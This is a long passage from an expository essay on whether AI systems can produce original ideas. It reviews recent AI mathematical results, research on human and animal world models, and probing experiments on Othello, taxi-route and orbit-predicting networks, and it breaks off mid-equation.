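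Sutton's point about evaluation still holds where there is no reliable test. For example, *LLM Daydreaming*, an essay from before the recent results, proposes a program that repeatedly picks two facts at random, asks a model for a surprising connection and has another model score the answer for novelty, coherence and usefulness. Generating connections this way is easy, but a critic that learned from the same texts as the generator may well share its blind spots, and its scores are far less trustworthy than Lean's check of a proof. The Decoder likewise treats it as an open question how far such systems can go beyond clearly testable tasks.

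A model also loses what it learned in context once the job is over, whereas Sutton wants systems that keep learning. For now, people and files partly make up for this by storing results that later models can read. Human scientists rely on libraries too, but they also remember what they learned recently.

### General relativity from the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, divides originality into interpolation, extrapolation and invention. A program that draws a new cat after seeing thousands of cats is interpolating. He counts AlphaGo's move 37 as extrapolation, because it went beyond what people had played while keeping to the rules. Invention would be creating a game as good as Go. His definitions are looser than the geometrical ones, and the last two are close to Boden's exploratory and transformational creativity.

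Hassabis has proposed testing for the highest level by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in November 1915. The cut-off would keep the theory out of the training data, and physicists could check the model's answer by its predictions. In 1911 Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc (a second is 1/3,600 of a degree). The finished theory gives about 1.75. It also accounts for a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 seconds of arc per century, which had puzzled astronomers since the nineteenth century.

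Many of the theory's ingredients were available by 1911, however. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and in 1907 he had the idea that a person in a small closed room can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854, and other mathematicians had since worked out how to calculate with them. Nobody had yet said that gravity is the curvature of space and time, or found the equations that relate it to matter. A sceptic could call a successful derivation a recombination of existing ideas, as one can with Darwin's theory.

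A failure would also be hard to interpret. In 2025 Daniel Göttlich and colleagues announced models trained only on old texts, with the earliest model's texts stopping at 1913. Each model had 80 billion tokens of training text, less than a hundredth of what Llama 3 had, so a model of this sort might fail simply because it had too little text to learn from. Nearly every physicist of the time failed too. Thousands of them had the material in 1911, but only Einstein arrived at general relativity, with David Hilbert close behind after learning of his work. A success would be impressive evidence of invention, provided the testers kept hints out of the prompt.

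### The record since 2024

In 2024 Ord wrote that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, seemed not to have produced any new results in mathematics or science. He thought this suggested that they were poor at hyperpolation, or predicting in a dimension along which the known examples don't vary. Google DeepMind had already published an arguable exception, FunSearch, in December 2023. In FunSearch, a language model wrote programs and a separate checker scored them. After around a million attempts, it found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. Whether this counts as a result from the language model depends on how much credit the search deserves.

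Others kept making Ord's point after 2024. *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*, an essay based on Ord's paper, put the number of wholly AI-driven scientific discoveries at "precisely zero". Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the turning point to the summer of 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems had known answers, but the results persuaded mathematicians to try the models on their own research.

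In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had proved a related result in the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved". A proof of the hypothesis came three months later, when forecasters had still been expecting one around 2035 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

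It was one of many results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Pagel used Wikipedia's list instead and found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

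Counterexamples, which a fast search can find without much insight, are a minority of AI results in two counts. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that they make up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found that they make up 21 per cent of the results in OpenAI's October release.

So Ord's remark about the record is out of date. His explanation for it is harder to judge, because we can't tell from a count of solved problems whether any of the proofs went beyond known methods.

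### What Claude added to the Riemann proof

Alpöge's own account of the Riemann proof gives some idea of who contributed what. He says the proof descends from one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new way to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain finite number systems. Stepanov wanted to show that an equation has few solutions. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and zero several times over, as (*x* − 3)² is zero twice at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *D*, unless it is zero everywhere, has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero *m* times at each of *N* solutions, then *mN* ≤ *D*, and so

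*N* ≤ *D*/*m*.

The more repeats he could build in for a given degree, the tighter the limit became.

Repeated zeros show up in a polynomial's derivatives, but whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly. Alpöge had found two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he guided the search to a setting where something similar might work. The substitute for repeated zeros was a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links for a sum of length *X*, so a sum over a million numbers needs about 1,000 links. In the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge says that tens of contributions left him in awe and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

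By this account, Alpöge chose the problem, the analogy and the direction, and Claude supplied important ideas as well as technical skill. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which has an interest in the story. Forshaw (2026) reports in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* that Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. But Alpöge doesn't hide his own part in it. His timeline begins with an argument that OpenAI released on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November, so at least one ingredient came from another company and was less than six weeks old at the time of the proof.

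### Old tricks and new ideas

According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. This fits Zador's judgement that it needed no new kind of mathematics. But Pagel thinks the 17 million lines almost certainly contain new connections between branches of the subject, and perhaps new techniques. No human has read every line, so nobody can say where these are. Rubinstein has begun a 265-page guide to the proof, with a list of the published results it uses. A finished list would make it much easier to see what the proof adds to those results.

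The October release contains a clearer example. Roman Sauer has a favourite trick that replaces a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts, he says that the trick and two papers based on it appear in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He calls the solutions "deeply creative", although the method was already known. He also repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and keep reusing them. If using an old trick in a surprising place counts as creative for Sauer, it should also count for the model.

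Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, writes of "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers, though he expects mathematicians to need time to understand them. Anthropic made a more modest claim for its August result, saying that models can "extend the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas". Both descriptions could be right, since a new idea can be made of old parts, like the one ChatGPT found for Gowers. So far, there is strong evidence that models find combinations that experts had missed, but little evidence on whether any model has introduced a concept comparable to Riemann's curved spaces.

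### Choosing the questions

Many mathematicians say that solving problems is only part of their work. Nicholas Williams, in Proofs and Prompts, says that they also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. Anderson describes hours of guessing at a statement, finding out why it is wrong and "carving out the right definitions". In nearly all the machine results so far, people had worked out the conjectures and definitions before the machine started.

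Idrissi values new concepts and explanations above solved problems, and writes that he hasn't seen much evidence of sustained theory-building in his own use of models. He published this three days before OpenAI's October release, and it reflects one person's experience with the models he had. Some evidence points the other way. In August, Claude proved a theorem nobody had asked for, which came out of a failed attempt at another problem. Pagel reports that in November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran posted a candidate theory of quantum gravity that he had developed over months of work with GPT-6 Astra. However, a person led that work, and physics has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for checking theories.

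Sutton's demand for evaluation is hardest to meet for new definitions. A proof is right or wrong when it appears, but the value of a definition becomes clear as other people find uses for it, which can take decades. Riemann's geometry was 61 years old when Einstein completed general relativity, which relies on it. A model can propose thousands of definitions in an afternoon, but so far neither models nor people have a quick way to identify the few that will matter.

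## Establishing that a mind has a model of the world

Einstein calculated how far the Sun would bend passing starlight before anyone had measured it. He had no measurements to interpolate between, but he could derive the answer from his account of how gravity works. World models matter to the dispute because a learner that knows how a situation works can answer questions about cases unlike any it has met. The shop's clerk, for instance, can predict that a 100-kilogram parcel will ruin the spring if she knows the spring is made of thin steel.

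It is harder to show that a learner has such a model. A correct answer isn't enough, because people also get correct answers from memory, resemblance or luck.

### What a model has to do

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that thinking consists largely of running models. He divided prediction into three steps. For example, an engineer translates a planned bridge into symbols such as numbers, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into a claim about the bridge, such as that it can carry a train.

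Some machines also model part of the world. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor used pulleys on levers to add up several regular oscillations and give the height of the tide. It worked like the tide in the respects that mattered, though it looked nothing like the sea. Craik called this shared way of working "relation-structure", and suggested that the nervous system has it as well. An animal with a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives in its head and pick the best. Craik admitted that the anatomical evidence was scanty.

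A model needs parts that correspond to parts of the world, and relations between those parts that correspond to relations in the world. Prediction alone isn't enough, since a printed tide table predicts the tide without being a model of it. In Kelvin's tide-predicting machine, some pulleys stand for the Moon's pull and others for the Sun's. If we disconnect the Moon's pulleys, the machine shows the tides of an Earth without a Moon, which the table doesn't contain.

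However, correspondence is easy to establish, as the mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928. If a heap has as many pebbles as France has towns, we can pair each pebble with a town and call two pebbles "linked" if a road joins their towns. The heap then has the structure of the French road network, but only because we defined the links that way. For a structure to count as a model, the learner must also use those relations to predict or plan. The philosopher Paweł Gładziejewski, who compares mental models to maps, adds two conditions. The user must be able to consult the model when the thing it represents is absent, and must be able to discover that the model is wrong.

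### Rats in mazes

In the 1920s, many psychologists thought that animals learn only by strengthening responses that bring a reward. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik tested this by running hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and made steadily fewer errors. Another never found food and improved only a little. A third found no food for ten days, then found it on the eleventh. The next day, these rats made about as few errors as those that had found food all along.

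The third group of rats must have learned a good deal about the maze before there was any food, and used that knowledge only when they had a reason to. Psychologists call this *latent learning*. It shows that rats can learn without a reward, but it doesn't show that they had a map. They might have learned only which corridor follows which turn, which would let them retrace a route but not work out a new one.

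In 1946, Tolman used a "sunburst" maze to test whether rats had a map of their surroundings. The rats first learned a roundabout route to food. The researchers then blocked that route and opened 18 new paths fanning out from the same starting platform, one of which led almost straight to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats, 19 (36 per cent) chose that path, compared with about 8 per cent expected from a random choice among the 12 paths that the researchers counted. Tolman concluded that rats have what he later called a *cognitive map*.

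Textbooks still present this as a classic result, but it has replicated poorly. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments with mazes of this kind. Subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of them. In 32 per cent they favoured paths next to the old route, and in 26 per cent they had no clear preference. The original maze also had a lamp behind the food, so the rats could have been heading for the light. Later experiments with rats rarely supported that explanation, but people in two virtual versions did rely on a visual cue. It is also unclear whether Tolman meant a picture in the head when he wrote of cognitive maps. Delmore, in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that later psychology has distorted how people read him.

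The best evidence for maps in rats now comes from their brains. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the hippocampus that fire when a rat is in a particular place, so parts of the rat's brain correspond to places. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded many such cells at once while rats returned to a known feeding spot in an open arena. Before a rat set off, the cells often fired in a sequence that traced the path it was about to take, even when the combination of start and goal was new to it. This is close to what Craik described, although a recording can't prove that the rat used the sequence to choose its path.

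### Models of described situations

People can also reason about places and objects they have only heard about. Philip Johnson-Laird, who took up Craik's idea in the 1980s, argued that they do this by building a small model of the situation described. Suppose you are told that the spoon is to the left of the knife and the plate is to the right of the knife. Only one layout fits that description. If the plate is instead to the right of the *spoon*, two layouts fit, because the plate could be on either side of the knife. The theory predicts that people make more mistakes when they must keep several layouts in mind. Ruth Byrne and Johnson-Laird confirmed this in 1989, including for questions that have the same answer in every layout.

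A more surprising prediction came from a computer program that Johnson-Laird had written to carry out his theory. Imagine that exactly one of these statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace in the hand, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace in the hand, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten in the hand, or both.

There can't be an ace in the hand, because an ace would make the first two statements both true. Yet nearly everyone says there can be one. According to Johnson-Laird, people model what makes each statement true and leave out what would have to be false at the same time, so when they consider the first statement, they picture only a hand with an ace in it.

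A theory that predicts an odd mistake in advance deserves more credit than one that only predicts right answers. But critics suspect that some participants read "exactly one is true" too loosely. A model that somebody builds for one puzzle and then forgets is also very different from lasting knowledge of how the world works.

### Towers of blocks

The most detailed modern version of Craik's proposal concerns everyday physics. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, suggest that people have an "intuitive physics engine", something like the software that makes objects fall and collide in a video game. In their first experiment, 13 people looked at pictures of 60 ten-block towers and rated from 1 to 7 how likely each was to fall.

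Battaglia and colleagues modelled the judgements in four steps:

1. Start with the true position of every block, and shift each one slightly at random, because a viewer can't see exactly where it is.
2. Add a small random push, about as strong as a light tap.
3. Let physics software work out, moment by moment, what happens to the blocks.
4. Repeat this several times and take the average share of blocks that fell.

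With *k* runs, the prediction is (*f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>k</sub>)/*k*, where *f*<sub>i</sub> is the share of blocks that fell in run *i*. The spread in people's answers suggested that they used only about three to seven runs.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. People correctly judged whether a tower would fall only 66 per cent of the time, and the model made similar errors. For example, one tower stood, though almost any small shift would have brought it down. Both people's ratings and the model's predictions put it among the least stable.

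Any one task might be solvable by a shortcut, so the stronger evidence is that the same engine, with almost the same settings, matched people's answers to quite different questions. In each row below, the last column shows how well the model matched people's answers after the researchers removed one thing from it.

| What people judged | Full model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a tower will fall | 0.92 | 0.64 without uncertainty |
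| Which way it will fall | 0.80 | 0.61 without uncertainty |
| Whether a tower of heavy and light blocks will fall | 0.80 | 0.63 if all blocks weigh the same |
| Which way that tower will fall | 0.78 | 0.41 if all blocks weigh the same |
| Which colour of block will mostly fall off a bumped table | 0.89 | 0.68 without the obstacles on the table |

Battaglia and colleagues also tried to predict the ratings from features such as a tower's height, without any physics. This always worked less well than simulation. But they chose the features themselves, and a learner with more data might find better ones. In 2016 Adam Lerer and colleagues trained a neural network on pictures of simulated towers, and it predicted whether real towers would fall about as well as people did. So matching people on that one question doesn't require a simulation. However, a learner that relies on features would need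 new ones for each new question, whereas the same physics engine works for all of them.

### Where the physics engine fails

People's intuitions are much worse on some other problems governed by the same physical laws. *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021) collects many examples. If somebody cuts the string of a swinging pendulum, people can place a bucket fairly accurately to catch the weight, but when they draw its path, they often get even the general shape wrong. People also make systematic mistakes about balance beams, although a balance beam is a simple tower. If people had a single accurate physics engine, it ought to work for all of these problems.

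People can also fail to use what they know. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson, an experienced diver, jumped into a harbour wearing a weight belt and carrying another in each hand for her friends. She sank straight to the bottom. She had handled lead belts for years and could explain at once what had gone wrong, but she had not predicted that she would sink.

A different kind of mistake is harder to reconcile with simulation. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020), in *Conjunction-Fallacy Errors in Physical Reasoning*, showed 60 people short clips in which a ball was falling towards a hole in some grass while a cannonball flew towards the ball. On average, people put the chance that the ball would end up on the grass at 37.4 per cent. For the same scenes, they put the chance that the cannonball would hit the ball *and* the ball would then end up on the grass at 44.7 per cent. The second event can't be more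 likely than the first, because it is one way for the first to happen. Somebody who ran ten simulations and counted the outcomes would never make this mistake, because every run in which the ball was hit and landed on the grass would also count as a run in which it landed on the grass.

Bass et al. (2022) reply that people simulate only the parts of a scene that seem relevant. When asked only about the ball, people may leave out the cannonball, so in their simulation the ball usually drops into the hole. Mentioning the cannonball makes them include it. This preserves the idea that people simulate, but we now need a theory of what they will judge relevant. According to *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning*, the mistake also appears in some other tasks.

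People may have to leave things out of their mental simulations. *The capacity limits of moving objects in the imagination* (2025) reports nine experiments in which 313 people watched moving objects and then imagined the motion continuing. They did well with one object, but with two, their answers fitted a model that moves one object at a time. Harvard Gazette's *Researchers uncover surprising limit on human imagination* (2025) adds that offering people "a bunch of money" made no difference. Someone with this limit probably could not run several full simulations of ten falling blocks. However, a tower stays in view while people judge it, and its blocks may move as a group. Grouped motion made the imagination task somewhat easier.

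Davis and colleagues think that people often use general rules instead of simulation. If an airline loses a locked suitcase containing a shirt and finds the suitcase three days later in another city, the owner knows the shirt is still inside. Nobody could simulate those three days, because nobody knows what happened. But the owner can infer the answer from the rule that an object in a closed container stays there. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* likewise notes that sufficiently general rules could be about as flexible as simulation.

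These objections count against the idea that the mind has a single, accurate engine much more than against the idea that it has world models. A rule about containers also has parts that stand for things, relates those parts as the things are related, and helps its owner predict, so it is a very small model in Craik's sense. The human mind may well hold many such models of different quality, and also use simulation where that is manageable.

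### What infants expect

Infants seem to understand some physics by five months, which is hard to explain if people learn all of it from experience. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen that swung backwards on a hinge, like a drawbridge. Then they put a box behind it. In one version the screen rose, hid the box and stopped when it reached the box. In the other it kept going until it lay flat, as if the box had vanished. Infants looked longer at the impossible version, which suggests they expected the hidden box to still be there and still be solid.

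From many studies like this, Spelke concluded that infants have *core knowledge*, a few inborn systems for understanding objects, other agents, numbers and space. She proposed that infants expect objects to hold together, move along continuous paths and affect one another only by contact. *Object geometry serves humans’ intuitive physics of stability* adds that infants as young as three months expect an unsupported object to fall.

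A well-known weakness of the method is that infants also look longer at things that are more interesting or more familiar. A screen that swings all the way round moves more than one that stops, so infants may look at it longer because of the movement. Researchers have argued over such explanations for decades. Three-month-olds have also already seen many things fall, so they have some experience of the world.

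Chicks avoid part of this problem, since they can walk soon after hatching and researchers can control what they see. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara raised chicks with a single small object, which the chicks treated as a companion. After the object disappeared, each chick faced two screens, only one of which was large enough to hide it. The chicks went to that one. They were only a few days old, so most of this knowledge seems to have come from evolution. Human babies may start with similar knowledge, but we can't raise them under such conditions to find out.

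### Predicting the senses

*Predictive processing* makes the world model central to everything the brain does. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and compares the prediction with what arrives. The brain can then reduce the difference, called the *prediction error*, by revising its model to fit the input or by moving the body so that the input fits the prediction.

How much the brain revises should depend on how reliable the input is. In a simple case,

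new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (input − old estimate),

where *w* is the reliability of the input divided by the total reliability of the input and the old estimate. Suppose you expect a parcel to weigh 2 kilograms, and when you lift it, it feels like 3. If the feeling is three times as reliable as your expectation, *w* is 3/4 and your new estimate is 2.75 kilograms. In the dark or in fog, the eyes are less reliable, so expectations should have more influence on what people see.

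The theory's main advocates draw different conclusions from it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argues that the brain is shut inside the skull and has to infer the hidden causes of its input. Andy Clark, also a philosopher, emphasises action more, and thinks the brain often gets by with predictions that take little computation because it can rely on the body and surroundings to do the rest. The neuroscientist Karl Friston makes the most ambitious claim, that any organism that stays alive can be described as keeping down a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never less than the organism's "surprise", −log *p*(*s*), where *p*(*s*) is the probability its model gives the sensations *s*.

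There is some good evidence that the brain predicts what it will hear. If a regular series of beeps skips one, the brain responds at the moment the missing beep was due. But expecting the next beep requires only a very simple model. Friston regards his free energy principle as mathematics that no experiment could refute, so it can't be evidence that brains contain rich models. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* offers a view closer to Craik's, in which the brain's models resemble their targets in structure and serve mainly to predict. Experiments would still have to show whether a particular brain has such a model of, say, springs.

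### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

A learner can predict well and still not know what would happen if someone intervened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl separates three levels of question: what to expect after seeing something, what will happen if we do something, and what would have happened if things had been different.

Suppose 20 days in 100 are stormy. A barometer's needle is low on 18 of those days, and on 8 of the other 80. When we *see* a low needle, the chance of a storm is 18 in 26, or about 69 per cent. If we push the needle down with a finger, the chance is still 20 per cent. In Pearl's notation,

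P(storm | low) = 0.69, but P(storm | do(low)) = 0.20.

A learner that has only watched barometers and the weather can correctly estimate the chance of a storm when the needle is low. It can't tell from those records how likely a storm is after someone pushes the needle down by hand, because the records would look the same if low needles caused storms. To work that out, the learner needs to know that air pressure both moves the needle and brings the storm.

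The third level requires reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. For example, if a storm blew down a fence last night, we might ask whether it would have stood with deeper posts. To answer, we have to infer the wind's strength from the damage, then work out what the same wind would have done to a fence with deeper posts. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues have proved that answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the next, however much data there is. The learner therefore has to bring some assumptions about how things work, as with the no-free-lunch theorem.

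Whether an animal distinguishes events it causes from events it only observes is a sharper test for a world model than prediction. In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues taught rats that a light was sometimes followed by a tone and sometimes by food. When the rats later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if they had inferred that the light must have come on. They looked much less when they had produced the tone themselves by pressing a new lever. This makes sense because a tone they produced is no evidence that the light came on, just as a barometer needle you have pushed is no evidence of a change in the weather. Critics replied that pressing the lever may have got in the way of looking for food.

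People seem to reach the third level even when they aren't told to. In 2017 Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues showed people two colliding balls and asked whether the first had caused the second to go through a gate. Their eyes often moved along the path the second ball would have taken without the collision. The screen didn't show that path, so they must have worked it out.

### Doing without a model

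Some researchers think this greatly overstates the importance of internal models. In the 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots that reacted directly to what their sensors detected, with no central map or plan. One of them, Herbert, wandered round offices collecting drinks cans. Brooks's slogan was that the world is its own best model, because it is always up to date and a robot can just look at it. He didn't rule out every kind of representation, though. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review with the same title as his best-known paper, quotes his later complaint that critics often thought he did.

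People can catch a ball without calculating where it will land. If a fielder runs so that the ball seems to rise at a steady speed in her view, she will arrive in the right place at the right time. This explains how people can be good at catching but bad at drawing trajectories. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes recent experiments in which people relied on similar shortcuts, which were good enough for the task but not flexible.

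The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that skilled adults, such as expert drivers and carpenters, respond directly to what a situation calls for without consulting a model. He and his brother Stuart had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still played at least as well as his opponent, a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he wasn't deliberately working through future positions. It doesn't show that he had no model, because much of what Battaglia and colleagues describe would also happen fast and without conscious thought.

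*Enactivists* go further. They see basic cognition as an activity of the whole animal in its surroundings, and Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that it involves no representations at all. The rings of a tree correspond to its age, but they aren't a true or false statement about it. By the same argument, a cell that fires in one corner of a room corresponds to that corner without representing it. Hutto and Myin can accept the recordings from rats and the infants' longer looks as signs that the animal is attuned to its world. They do allow representations in thinking that depends on language.

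Tree rings correspond to a tree's past growth, but the tree doesn't use them to plan, so correspondence alone doesn't establish that something has a model of the world. A rat's place cells, however, seem to fire in patterns that correspond to places the rat has not yet reached. If enactivists accept that a structure inside the rat mirrors the room and helps it choose a path, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "representation". Whatever we call it, that structure would explain how the rat copes with a new starting point.

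The case against internal models is most convincing for tasks in which people can observe the world as they act. A fielder can catch a ball by running so that its apparent motion stays steady, but this method fails once the ball goes behind a wall. Yet people can say quite accurately when a single ball that has vanished from a screen will land. Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model doesn't help someone reason about a bridge that nobody has built, or a fence as it was last night. These cases matter most for generalisation because the learner can't look up the answer in its surroundings.

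### Where the model comes from

The evidence doesn't support a clean division between having a world model and recombining or interpolating from experience, though people sometimes present them as alternatives. Tolman and Honzik's rats learned about their maze by walking through it. Eichenbaum (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in navigation is memory*, argues that the hippocampus supports navigation because it organises memories by how they are related, so even the cognitive map may be a use of memory rather than something separate from it.

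Running a model also looks a lot like recombination. Battaglia and colleagues remark that people can tell that a cast-iron pan would endanger a stack of dishes more than a paper plate would, without having tried either. People do this by combining what they already know about pans, dishes and weight in a new way. This is compositional generalisation applied to objects and forces instead of words. It fits the claim that new ideas are recombinations, if the parts being recombined can include rules about how things behave.

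It fits less well with interpolation. Someone who interpolates between remembered towers should do worst on towers unlike any they remember, whereas someone who runs a model should do worst where the model is wrong or its input is uncertain, as with the delicately balanced tower. Researchers could use this difference to test the two accounts if they knew which towers a person had seen. In the experiment, practice and feedback over six rounds made no detectable difference, so the participants must already have had the ability. It could have come from years of handling objects, from evolution or from both.

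A model of the world can also work well in some situations and be useless in others. Davis and colleagues mention the gyroscope, a spinning wheel that seems to defy gravity when somebody supports it at one end. It obeys the same laws as a tower of blocks, but people can't predict how it will move, and can hardly believe what they see even when they are holding one. A physics student can predict its motion using equations that took other people centuries to work out.

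## Testing an artificial system for a world model

An artificial network is easier to examine than a person's brain, because researchers can record every number it computes, change some of them and run it again. They can look for a representation of the world inside the network, check whether its answers are consistent with a single world, and test whether what it learned helps with a new task. Each of these tests is harder to pass by luck than the one before. A mathematical proof also shows that some agents must contain a predictive model.

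### Reading a board out of a network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random legal games, written as lists of squares such as "A4". They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memory can't explain this, because when they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves and trained the model again, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

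To find out whether the network kept track of the board, researchers used a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the numbers inside another network. The probes classified each square as empty, black or white. The best one misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares. A similar probe on an untrained network misclassified about 26 per cent, so the low error rate wasn't due to the probe alone.

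A probe can also find information that the network never uses. So Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the internal numbers were left unchanged. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce.

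Earlier *linear* probes, the simplest kind, which only take weighted sums, had error rates above 20 per cent when trained to label discs black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, roles that black and white swap every turn. A linear probe trained to label discs "mine" or "yours" classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. Adding a fixed list of numbers at each layer was then enough to change a disc in the network's record of the board.

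A network that passes both parts of this test has information about the board and uses it to choose moves. We can conclude much less from a failure, since one became a success when researchers labelled the discs differently. Researchers also have to know what to look for, which is easy for a board game and much harder for a model trained on text about almost everything.

The network's internal board representation explains only part of how it chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where a probe could read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it also uses simpler methods late in the game, when few squares are empty. Altering the board representation still changed its moves in these positions, so it seems to use several methods at once.

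### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested whether a network's behaviour fits one consistent world. They represented Manhattan taxi journeys as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions, and trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random wandering. The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97 per cent of the time.

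Nearly all the turns these networks predicted were legal, but that is weak evidence that they had learned a map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

A stricter test compares two different routes that reach the same corner on the way to the same destination. Anyone with a street map would allow the same onward routes after either one. The "same corner" score below measures how well each network does this, where 1 is perfect. For the detour columns, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

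| Training routes | Probe finds the current corner | Same corner | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The routes in the first row averaged about 40 steps in training, so a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each step affects roughly one route in three. Valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, so almost any detour seems to have been enough to make the network produce an invalid route. Yet a probe could usually identify the current corner from the network's internal activations, so this first kind of test can miss a lot.

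The researchers also reconstructed street maps from the networks' routes. The best-known map has streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over other streets. Random errors can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. An incoherent map is a warning sign, but it doesn't always lead to bad directions. The network that produced this one, which was trained on random walks, coped best with detours, and 97 per cent of its routes were valid even when half of all turns were detours.

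A network that passes the corner test behaves as if it had a single map, however it works internally. A network that fails doesn't base all its answers on a single correct map, though it may have good maps of some areas. The failure may also come from a particular design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that networks with 48 layers instead of 12 did substantially better in a 2025 rerun of the taxi test. The rerun also changed the test so that no route needed more planning than those in training.

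Training data mattered in Othello too. The network trained on random games did well on this kind of test, while one trained on championship games did badly and failed when unexpected moves were forced on it. Good players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches, so predicting championship games depends less on having learned the whole game.

Vafa and colleagues also tested language models on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues could follow, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

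### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses in 1609. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by gravity, a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that learns the paths also learns something like the force.

They trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where planets would go next were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999 (an *R*² of 1 means no error). Then they gave it some further training on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is

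*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²,

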